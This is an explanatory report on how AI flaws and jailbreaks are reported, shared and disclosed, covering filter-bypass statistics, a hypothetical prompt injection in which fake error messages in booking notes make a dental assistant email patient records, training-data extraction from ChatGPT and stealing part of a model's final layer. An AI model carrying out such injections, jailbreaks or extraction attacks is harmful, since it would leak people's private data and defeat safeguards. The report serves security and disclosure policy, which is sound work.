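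Determined attackers got past Anthropic's older filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the question and answer together, which was meant to block the whole class of attacks. Testers found two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, down from 13 in 695,000. The drop may be partly luck, since at the old rate there was about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts still found universal jailbreaks in a later version, using automated tools and substantial effort. In 1,700 hours of testing on the newest version, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

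A defender can close every hole much sooner if each repair covers a whole class of attacks rather than a single one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how long this takes. If N attacks are equally likely and each discovery leads to a repair of that attack alone, the expected number of discoveries is N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). For 1,000 attacks this is about 7,500, because attackers keep rediscovering old ones. With infinitely many unrelated attacks, the defender would never finish. If the attacks instead fall into ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the same formula gives about 29. If each of those repairs has only a 50% chance of working, the figure doubles, which is still manageable.

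Google is therefore probably right that no company will run out of jailbreaks to fix. But that doesn't justify ignoring a reported jailbreak, because a retrained filter can block it and similar ones within days or weeks, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report, however, that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Either the developers hadn't tried to block those techniques, or blocking each one separately didn't stop the combinations.

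Google has a better argument about payment. Brown and Jaycox explain that it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters in a bounty program that pays only the first person to report a flaw. This is a reason not to pay for jailbreak reports, but it doesn't affect whether Google can fix the jailbreaks.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. If someone then reports a flaw, the developer can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies or make anyone run a filter.

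This matters less for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A clinic that runs an open-weight model could be harmed by instructions planted in a note, so it has good reason to install a better version or restrict the assistant's permissions. Someone who wants the model's help with an attack would rather keep the old copy.

That person may not need a jailbreak either, because people can alter an open model to remove its refusals. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compared a model with a copy altered this way on repairing vulnerable Java programs. The altered copy gave usable answers 68% of the time, compared with 30% for the original, and 33% of its attempts produced a patch that compiled, compared with 9%. It had plainly kept its technical skill. Since the task was defensive, the original's refusals also hindered legitimate work.

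The developer's last good chance to fix a flaw that allows deliberate misuse of an open-weight model is before release. After that, the developer can use a report to improve the next model and warn the companies that host the current one.

### Deciding to live with a flaw

Sometimes a company thinks none of the available repairs is worth making. Someone with the authority to switch the feature off should then decide whether to accept the risk. An engineer may have to propose accepting it, but shouldn't be held responsible for the decision.

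That person should sign a record of what an attacker could do, how often the attack worked, which repairs the company rejected and why, and what limits the damage in the meantime. The record also needs a review date, with an earlier review if the product gets a new model or tool, or if attacks begin. Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from keeping this record, but without it nobody can later tell whether the company accepted the flaw or forgot about it.

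Users need to know which feature carries the risk, what could happen and how to reduce that risk, but they don't need the text of the attack. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as internet access for its coding agent Codex, and explains the danger on the settings screen. OpenAI concedes that the industry's protections do not yet fully address these risks. It plans to remove each label once it decides that the protections are sufficient to do so, but has not published a threshold for that decision.

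Other companies have told users less. Researchers showed they could hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through GitHub Actions, a service that runs programming tasks automatically. All three companies paid bounties, but none published an advisory, according to The Next Web. A customer using one of those agents would have had no official warning to check the agent's permissions.

A warning label also reaches only the person who changes the settings. If the dental firm put a warning label on its assistant's email feature, a clinic manager could decide that the convenience was worth the risk. The patients whose records the assistant can read would never see the label, so the firm should leave the feature off until a clinic turns it on.

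## How does a report reach every developer it concerns?

When the dental firm stops its assistant from emailing strangers, it makes its own clinics safer but does nothing for a law firm whose assistant runs on the same model. Somebody has to tell the law firm, the company that trained the model, and perhaps that company's competitors. At present, that is usually the job of whoever found the flaw.

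Ordinary software has a version of this problem because many programs contain the same borrowed code. In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) proposed a protocol for reports that involve several parties and wrote that CERT/CC saw less and less point in treating such cases as a separate category.

### How one flaw gets into many products

An attack that works on one model often works on another. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call these flaws "transferable". A developer's model can therefore be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried on it.

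Flaws also spread through shared components. CVE-2023-29374, the vulnerability that let attackers run their own code through a language model, was in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. Any product that used the affected part of LangChain could have the same bug.

Many companies build products on models they did not train, often without telling the public which model they use. Longpre and Appel point out that this makes it hard to list everyone who could use a report.

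### An invented flaw and the people who can fix it

Suppose a researcher finds that the dental firm's assistant acts on any booking note formatted like an automatic error message. Such a note can make it email the appointment book to a stranger. The firm rents the model from a cloud host, which runs it under licence from the developer. The researcher can see only the dental firm's name, so she reports the flaw to the firm.

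- The clinic can switch off the email feature today, search its sent messages for leaks and warn any patients whose details got out. It can do nothing for the clinic next door.
- The dental firm can restrict the assistant to known email addresses, which stops this leak at all its clinics.
- The cloud host can filter out notes that imitate error messages for every business that rents the model from it. It also has a list of those businesses, which the dental firm does not. But it may not know which of them let the model send email.
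- The developer can train the next version of the model to distrust such notes. That may take months, and customers who stay on the old version won't benefit.

A rival developer's model may fall for the same format, and none of these changes would protect its customers.

The dental firm could finish its repair in an afternoon and close the report. Its own customers would then be safe, so it would have little reason to spend time finding the right person at the host or the developer. The host and the developer might not learn about the fake error messages until someone used one against the law firm.

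Sending everyone the full report would also be a mistake. The developer and the host need the exact note, the outputs and the success rate, while a clinic only needs to know which feature to switch off. If the host sent the note to thousands of business customers before its filter was ready, it would give the attack to many strangers.

The parties will also be at different stages. In Householder's protocol, each participant tracks the embargo, its own work on the report, and the state of the case, including whether a fix is ready, whether anyone has deployed it, and whether attacks have begun. The dental firm could have deployed its fix before the developer opened the report.

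### A standard report and a central desk

As a general solution, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report and better ways to distribute it. It also calls for legal protection for researchers and broader disclosure programmes. Its 34 authors come from universities, security companies, and AI developers including Google and Microsoft.

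The standard report identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists any policies the flaw violates. Tags help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the finder should also include statistics on how often the bad output appears.

The finder would send this report to a new AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would pass it to whichever data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies it concerned, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time.

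In the dental case, the researcher would write one report and the Center would find the developer and the host. The Center would still depend on the host to warn the law firm, because it would not have the host's customer list. Longpre and Appel do not say who would run the Center or pay for it.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

In 2026 several of the same people published FLARE-AI, which covers the reporting form and part of how reports are distributed. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues audited 12 existing reporting systems. Eleven accept reports from the public. The twelfth, from the OECD, is a proposed framework that some governments use internally.

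| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
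| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine had a way to make them public. The researchers looked at most of the forms in mid-2025. Anthropic has since closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports, so its row may be out of date.

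The last column records only whether an organisation has a process for sharing, and three of the developers' four forms meet that criterion. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

A finder who wanted to report one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security team and CERT/CC would have to fill in at least 30 required fields across four forms. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people would presumably report to only one.

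The paper groups the difficulties into five problems:

- Finders don't know where to go. Many of the AI researchers consulted had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.
- Organisations accept different flaws and classify them differently. Google, for example, defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three. The incident databases use different lists of harms, so a category in one may have no equivalent in another.
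- Forms omit details that triage teams need. Recipients said it was critical to know whether a finder had already published or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.
- Reports tend to stay where they arrive. Even organisations that share them lack a common format that other organisations' software can read.
- Finders get little guidance about evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children made by an image generator. Only the AI Incident Database's form gave any.

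Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four came from coordination bodies (two from CERT/CC, one each from CISA and MITRE). The rest came from safety organisations, incident databases, bounty platforms and policy groups. The experts tried prototypes and commented on the questions, and security researchers used the form to report real flaws they had found earlier.

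Security researchers wanted a short reporting form, because a long one would put people off, but developers wanted enough detail to replicate the flaw and find the right internal team. Academics objected to a single rating for harm. A chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage to any one of them but a lot across a society, so the final form rates harm to individuals and harm to society separately.

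The experts were mostly North American and European. Nine worked for AI developers, but none for a Chinese company, which is a serious gap in a system meant to reach every affected developer.

### How FLARE-AI works

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

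The answers to the form's first two questions determine the type of report. The dental researcher would answer no and then yes, so hers is a vulnerability report. If an attacker had already used the fake error message, she would answer yes to both and file a security incident. A flaw with no attacker is filed as a hazard report or, if it has already done harm, as a real-world incident. The form then shows only the questions that apply to that type. Six fields are required, and a finder who has the time can fill in up to 30.

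The paper is inconsistent about anonymity. It lists a "reporter identifier" as a required field, but makes contact details optional and counts FLARE-AI as allowing anonymous reports. The identifier may be a code instead of a name, but a finder who fears a lawsuit would want to know which it is.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a structured file that other programs can read. CERT/CC's software could copy the affected model, severity and description from the file into its own records. The file can also include the details needed to request a CVE number.

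A well-formatted report can still contain wrong answers, so someone at the receiving end has to read the description. The paper's sample report describes researchers who extracted part of an OpenAI model by sending it carefully chosen queries. It lists "testing" as the method of discovery but classifies the case as a real-world incident in which harm had occurred.

FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model and the kind of flaw, including developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses which to use. Developers are supposed to receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive only information suitable for the public. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI's server keeps no copy.

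If the reporter answers yes to the third question, which covers child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI stops the submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Child safety experts had suggested that the evidence go to the authorities while FLARE-AI carried a separate report naming only the model and the risk, but the published design blocks these reports altogether. This is safer for the reporter, but the developer may then hear nothing through FLARE-AI about what its model can produce.

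Longpre and colleagues had not measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination. Their evidence was feedback from people who tried it, which can show that a form is easier to fill in but not that more flaws get fixed. When Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it gave users a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as early-stage in August, and there seem to be no public figures on its use since then.

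### What CERT/CC does with an AI report

CERT/CC, one of the recipients, is the closest existing equivalent to the proposed coordination centre. A FLARE-AI report enters VINCE, the online system CERT/CC already uses for software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, after reviewing the report with AISIRT and alerting the affected companies, CERT/CC can issue a CVE number and publish a vulnerability note so that companies it did not know about can also learn of the flaw.

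The review is valuable because it covers more than the reported product. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says that someone who spots a problem in one system is not checking whether other vendors have the same structural weakness. In the dental case, CERT/CC could ask the developer's competitors to try the fake error message on their own models. The researcher could ask too, but the competitors would be more likely to answer CERT/CC.

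CERT/CC handled AI cases before FLARE-AI existed. In 2024, Householder and others there published their lessons from coordinating machine learning vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues cite that paper to support their conclusion that AI flaw reporting remains fragmented and inconsistent.

More reports will not help much if nobody has time to read them. According to the CVE Program, responses to a poll at a CVE conference in July 2026 indicated a sharp rise in workload. About half of the people polled worked on receiving and checking reports. A tool that makes it easy to send one report to a dozen organisations could add to that workload, especially if people use AI to write the reports.

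### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

Whether the dental researcher's flaw gets a CVE number depends on where the flaw is. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook by the programme's AI working group on when vulnerabilities in AI systems should receive numbers. It covers prompt injection and bugs that run an attacker's code when a model file is loaded. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built on AI models rather than in the models.

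On that reasoning, the leak in the dental assistant would probably qualify, as EchoLeak did, and a bug in a shared toolkit such as LangChain qualifies easily. The model's general tendency to treat fake error messages as real probably would not qualify. The board discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses, so borderline cases may be decided either way.

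Longpre and colleagues write that the CVE system had recorded only two vulnerabilities related to machine learning, one in 2020 and one in 2023. That count can't be right for AI products in general, since EchoLeak received a CVE number in 2025. It may be more accurate for flaws in models themselves.

This means a shared number is less likely to exist where it would be most useful. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models concerns more people than a leak in one dental program, but the five companies may have no common identifier to use when they discuss it.

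### Sharing between rivals

The largest developers also have a private arrangement. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

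The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a competitor to improve its own filters, but not to improve its model in ways unrelated to safety.

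In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these had supported their efforts to improve their systems. It didn't say how many jailbreaks members had shared or how quickly the information had reached other members, and it gave no example of a repair.

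This is compatible with the finding that developers seldom share reports with competitors, because the audit covered public processes and the Forum's exchanges are confidential. But a finder who sends a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the other five will receive it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

The agreement also covers few of the parties in the dental case. If the host were Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it might learn of the fake error message from another member, but the dental firm, the law firm and xAI would not. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, so small businesses that build on the models will probably have to wait.

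### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third party that would grade jailbreaks and take reports from users and outside researchers all year round. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo long enough for repairs, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund provided by the developers.

Under the Forum's agreement, a developer that receives a report chooses whether to tell its competitors. A clearinghouse would tell them all, so one company's reluctance to share could not delay the others' fixes. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the developer took to fix them.

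Developers may object to those statistics because they would be paying an organisation that publishes evidence that they are slow, and because a developer that looked hard for jailbreaks could seem worse than one that ignored them. Signing up would be easier if most competitors did so together, or if large customers demanded it.

Some bounty programmes also impose confidentiality terms that may stop a finder from telling a second developer or a clearinghouse about a jailbreak. The US government has a clearinghouse project called Gold Eagle, but experts consider its promises overblown, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026).

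### How many people should know before a fix exists?

Wider sharing lets developers work on repairs at the same time. If ten companies' models have the same flaw and the finder reports it to them one after another, the last may start its repair months after the first. An early repair can make things worse for the other companies if an attacker notices that a technique has stopped working on one model and tries it on the others.

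Sharing a report with more recipients raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak is then about 11% with 12 recipients (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 95% with 300. The 1% is invented, but at any plausible figure, telling every business that builds on a popular model is close to publishing the jailbreak.

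Whether an 11% risk is worth taking depends mostly on how easily attackers could find the jailbreak themselves. Some universal jailbreaks only combine simple, public techniques, so keeping one from 11 of 12 developers protects very little. Secrecy protects more when a jailbreak took an expert 100 hours to find, and a coordinator could then reasonably tell only the developers whose models it had worked on.

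Keeping many unpatched flaws in one place creates a different danger, because a single break-in would expose all of them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed FLARE-AI to avoid keeping reports. That protects FLARE-AI's own server, but the recipients still store the reports, and 12 inboxes are not obviously safer than one well-guarded database. A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an extremely attractive target and would need correspondingly strong security.

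Competing developers have their own reasons not to share reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing can quickly lose its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. A developer that shares a jailbreak admits that its own safeguards failed, and a rival whose model resists the attack learns that it has an advantage. The Forum's limits on how recipients use shared information reduce the risk that a rival will exploit that advantage, but the rival still knows about it.

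It makes sense for the finder or a coordinator to send the report, so that no company has to tell its competitors about its own failure. Developers and hosts that can block the attack should get the full text first. Businesses further down the chain should get a warning that names the feature to restrict but leaves out the prompt. The dental firm could act on that warning within an hour, and an attacker would learn much less from it if it leaked.

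Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse host shared collections of jailbreaks for training filters. These would be useful, but they would stay dangerous to any developer that was slow to retrain. The clearinghouse could instead delete the text of an attack once every affected developer had confirmed a fix, and keep only the dates and ratings it needed for its statistics. A break-in would then expose only unfixed flaws, and developers would still have their own copies of the attacks for regression tests.

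## When may a finding be published, and how much of it?

A finder can tell developers and hosts about a flaw in confidence, but anything she publishes also reaches attackers. For the dental firm's guessable web address, the main question was when to publish, because the details became harmless at every clinic that installed the fix. Part of a finding about an AI system may stay dangerous long after the agreed publication date, so the finder also has to decide how much to publish.

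### Five tests, and where they conflict

Disclosure policies and researchers rely on some mixture of five tests:

- The vendor knows about the flaw and has had time to act.
- Users can protect themselves by installing a fix or switching something off.
- Secrecy no longer protects much, because the vendor has fixed the flaw, somebody has already published it, or attackers are using it.
- The published details help defenders more than attackers.
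- Other developers with the same flaw know about it too.

These tests often conflict. When attackers are already using a flaw, users need a warning immediately, but the vendor may not have a fix yet, and publishing full details would attract more attackers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. For a flaw under attack, it sets a target of seven days for a patch or other mitigation, with up to seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time.

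When a flaw affects several developers' systems, publishing it before all of them have fixed it endangers users of the systems that are still vulnerable. But if publication waits for every developer, the slowest one determines when the public learns of the flaw.

Jailbreaks make two of the tests hard to apply. The person using a jailbreak is usually the attacker, and the possible victims have nothing to install or switch off, so a rule that users must be able to protect themselves before publication would keep every unfixed jailbreak secret forever. Details that help only defenders are also hard to find, because the prompt another developer needs to train its filters is all an attacker needs.

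Publishing in stages avoids some of these conflicts. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, would reveal a vulnerability's existence about a week after reporting it. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Attackers would learn very little from a similar notice about a jailbreak, since most probably assume that every model has one.

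### Deadlines when no fix is coming

A fixed deadline gives a vendor a reason to hurry only if the finder will publish when the vendor misses it. Under its November 2026 policy, Project Zero publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich writes that negotiating with vendors, for instance over whether a bug is fixed, is becoming unmanageable.

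Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change applies to reports from 1 January 2027, and a maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero had just dropped.

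Project Zero has the better argument when the software is open source, because attackers can read the patch. Neither argument matters much for a hosted chatbot, because attackers can't read a repaired filter and users get the repair without installing anything.

Short deadlines are hard to keep. In June, VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had not published ten of its findings even though its own 90-day deadline had passed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, but unless maintainers start patching much faster, a 30-day deadline will make many unpatched bugs public.

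The deadline is meant to get a vendor to ship a fix before the finding is published, but for many AI flaws the vendor can ship only an improvement, however long the deadline is. Suppose the dental firm retrains its assistant, and a planted note that used to work 70% of the time now works 5% of the time. The firm may consider the flaw fixed while the researcher does not. If the retraining achieves nothing, publishing the note on day 90 will expose the clinics as much as publishing it on day one would have.

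A deadline is still useful if it applies to a particular mitigation. The firm could agree to a 30-day deadline for blocking the assistant from emailing strangers, which takes only ordinary programming. The researcher would then publish a description of the leak and the new restriction. If other planted notes could still mislead the model, she would hold those back and set a date to reconsider publishing them.

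### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

Two research disclosures from before the current policies dealt with flaws that the vendors could not fully fix. The earlier one, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), described a way to make ChatGPT recite its training data. The researchers asked it to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually produced other text instead, some of it copied exactly from the training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 training examples. The output often included real contact details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

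The team's post for general readers, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the timeline. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July while working on another paper. On 31 July the team matched the output to a public dataset and realised it was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. They also sent drafts to the makers of the openly available models in the study, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral.

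After the 90 days, the team held back very little. They published the prompt, a transcript and 100 of the longest passages they had recovered. They considered this safe, and the attack had not worked on any other production model they tested. They also wanted to warn companies not to use language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards.

The team's reasoning implies, though, that no quick repair would remove the vulnerability. A filter for repeated words would block this attack, but ChatGPT would still have memorised the data, and a different prompt might get it out. If the researchers had waited for a complete fix, they might never have published. The people whose phone numbers ChatGPT had memorised couldn't protect themselves whether or not the researchers published.

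Leaving out the prompt would have preserved most of the warning but made the claim harder for others to check. It would also have offered less protection than it seemed to, because several other researchers had independently found the same trick in early August, before OpenAI received the draft, and at least one had posted about it. These researchers had not realised that the strange output was training data.

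### Part of a production model, 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered something that OpenAI had deliberately kept secret. At each step, a language model reduces the text so far to a list of h internal numbers. Its final layer, a matrix W, turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × internal numbers

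The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the width of the model, is only a few thousand. Each list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W, so someone who collects more than h lists can calculate the extra ones from the earlier ones. Counting the independent lists therefore gives h, which is a clue to the model's total size. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown h × h matrix that multiplies it.

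OpenAI and Google did not show customers the full list of scores, but let them raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. This let the team reconstruct the list a few tokens at a time. Extracting the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, cost less than $20.

A web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the team disclosed its method. The team had known of it since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular services that a variant might affect. After a 90-day period Google changed its interface, OpenAI did the same on 3 March, and the team then published.

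Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from its models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. They published the method, possible defences and the widths of the older models, which OpenAI had since retired. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of two GPT-3.5 Turbo models. They chose not to extract those models' full final layers, although they estimated doing so would cost only about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. They deleted all the data from the attack.

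The companies' repair also left the attack possible, though considerably more expensive, by restricting queries that both changed scores and displayed probabilities. Carlini and colleagues argued that the vulnerability existed whether or not they reported it, and that attackers were likely to find something so simple. Another team found it at about the same time.

Publishing the method but withholding the stolen widths of current models worked well. Any company designing an interface could learn from the method, while the widths would mostly have helped competitors and attackers. A jailbreak is harder to split this way because the method is often the most dangerous part.

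### What the bounties let finders publish

Neither research team had signed a bounty agreement that kept its findings secret indefinitely, but people who report biological jailbreaks for payment must now accept much stricter terms.

| Programme | Who can take part | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Findings are confidential | No clear permission |
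| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Allowed once both sides agree on timing | Allowed |
| Anthropic's ordinary security bounty | Anyone | Allowed after written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws in their products |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's ongoing programme, announced in July, also requires such an agreement. Participants in Anthropic's equivalent may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, how the filters work or which models they tested.

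According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, requires no confidentiality agreement, and lets finders report the same jailbreak to other vendors. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities in other services. However, it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may.

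Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because it was under more outside pressure after the US government's action against Fable 5. That is plausible, but the risks also differ. A software company can patch a bug that a jailbroken model found, while no one can quickly protect people against a new pathogen. This difference justifies stricter rules for publishing the prompts and answers from biological jailbreaks, but it is a much weaker reason to keep quiet about a biological jailbreak that no longer works.

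### How much secrecy is reasonable?

If someone posts a working biological jailbreak, anyone can copy it into a chatbot and ask for dangerous instructions. Even after the developer blocks it, a small change may get it past the filter again, or it may still work on a competitor's model. Confidentiality also lets a company give testers more help. Anthropic supplies its participants with harmful biology questions and free access to a protected model, and it would be reckless to hand those questions to people who might publish them. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes the UK's NCSC as saying that open programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses bring in more varied reports, but invitation-only ones make the risks easier to manage.

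These are good reasons to withhold the prompt, the questions and the answers, but they don't justify making a finder hide that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to block it. The news that a developer blocked a universal jailbreak in 40 days is of almost no use to an attacker, but it could be quite useful to a government deciding whether to rely on that developer's safeguards.

Indefinite secrecy also stops the finder from warning others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant in either biology bounty may report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model has the same flaw. They point out that many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X, and that Hacker News users reacted badly to OpenAI's confidentiality terms. One user wrote that the work suited their interests but that signing was "a lot to ask". If even a few capable people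 stayed away, OpenAI lost reports it wanted, though we can't tell from forum comments how many did.

In May 2026, similar objections led Anthropic to loosen the confidentiality terms of Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos to find software vulnerabilities, according to Quartz (2026). Lawmakers and others had complained that smaller organisations could not learn what the roughly 50 participants had found. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

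A company could argue that nobody has to sign the terms, and that it can warn its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum more safely than a finder can. But most companies that build on the models don't belong to the Forum. People who refuse the terms can still report universal biological jailbreaks to Anthropic through a public form, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook when they write that no safe method exists outside the bounties.

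Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. This would cause the companies some embarrassment but reduce safety very little. "High level" is hard to define, because one sentence about a simple jailbreak may be enough for a reader to rebuild it. The finder and the company would do better to agree on the wording before the company fixes the flaw.

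### If one person's model can find a flaw, so can another's

While AI companies were asking jailbreak finders to keep quiet indefinitely, some open-source maintainers were giving up on embargoes. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, started the debate about embargoes on a security mailing list in April 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to presume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. If so, an embargo would do little to keep such a flaw secret.

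Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel, already worked that way, releasing fixes promptly and leaving unneeded details out of the public descriptions. Tarreau (2026) wrote in the same discussion that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He thought a determined attacker could get the same results by running a small model several times. Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat cited his company's duplicate reports as evidence, and Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle noted that maintainers of the kernel and of widely used DNS servers seemed to agree with Stanley.

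The kernel developers have since made this a rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report the same bug, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes Torvalds, who created Linux, calling such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". But the developers ask finders not to post the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug). Maintainers can request it privately.

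Others defended embargoes. Some of Stanley's colleagues told him that searching with a language model is slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a bug this way is like saying that someone could find any bug with enough time and money. ROI AI (2026), a company, argued that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that embargoes have drawbacks too, and no benefit if another person finds the same flaw with the same tool. An honest finder would send the maintainer a duplicate report, but a dishonest one would attack users while the maintainer kept the flaw secret. ROI AI accepted that embargoes have drawbacks, but answered that engineers who describe vulnerabilities in detail in public show attackers how to exploit them.

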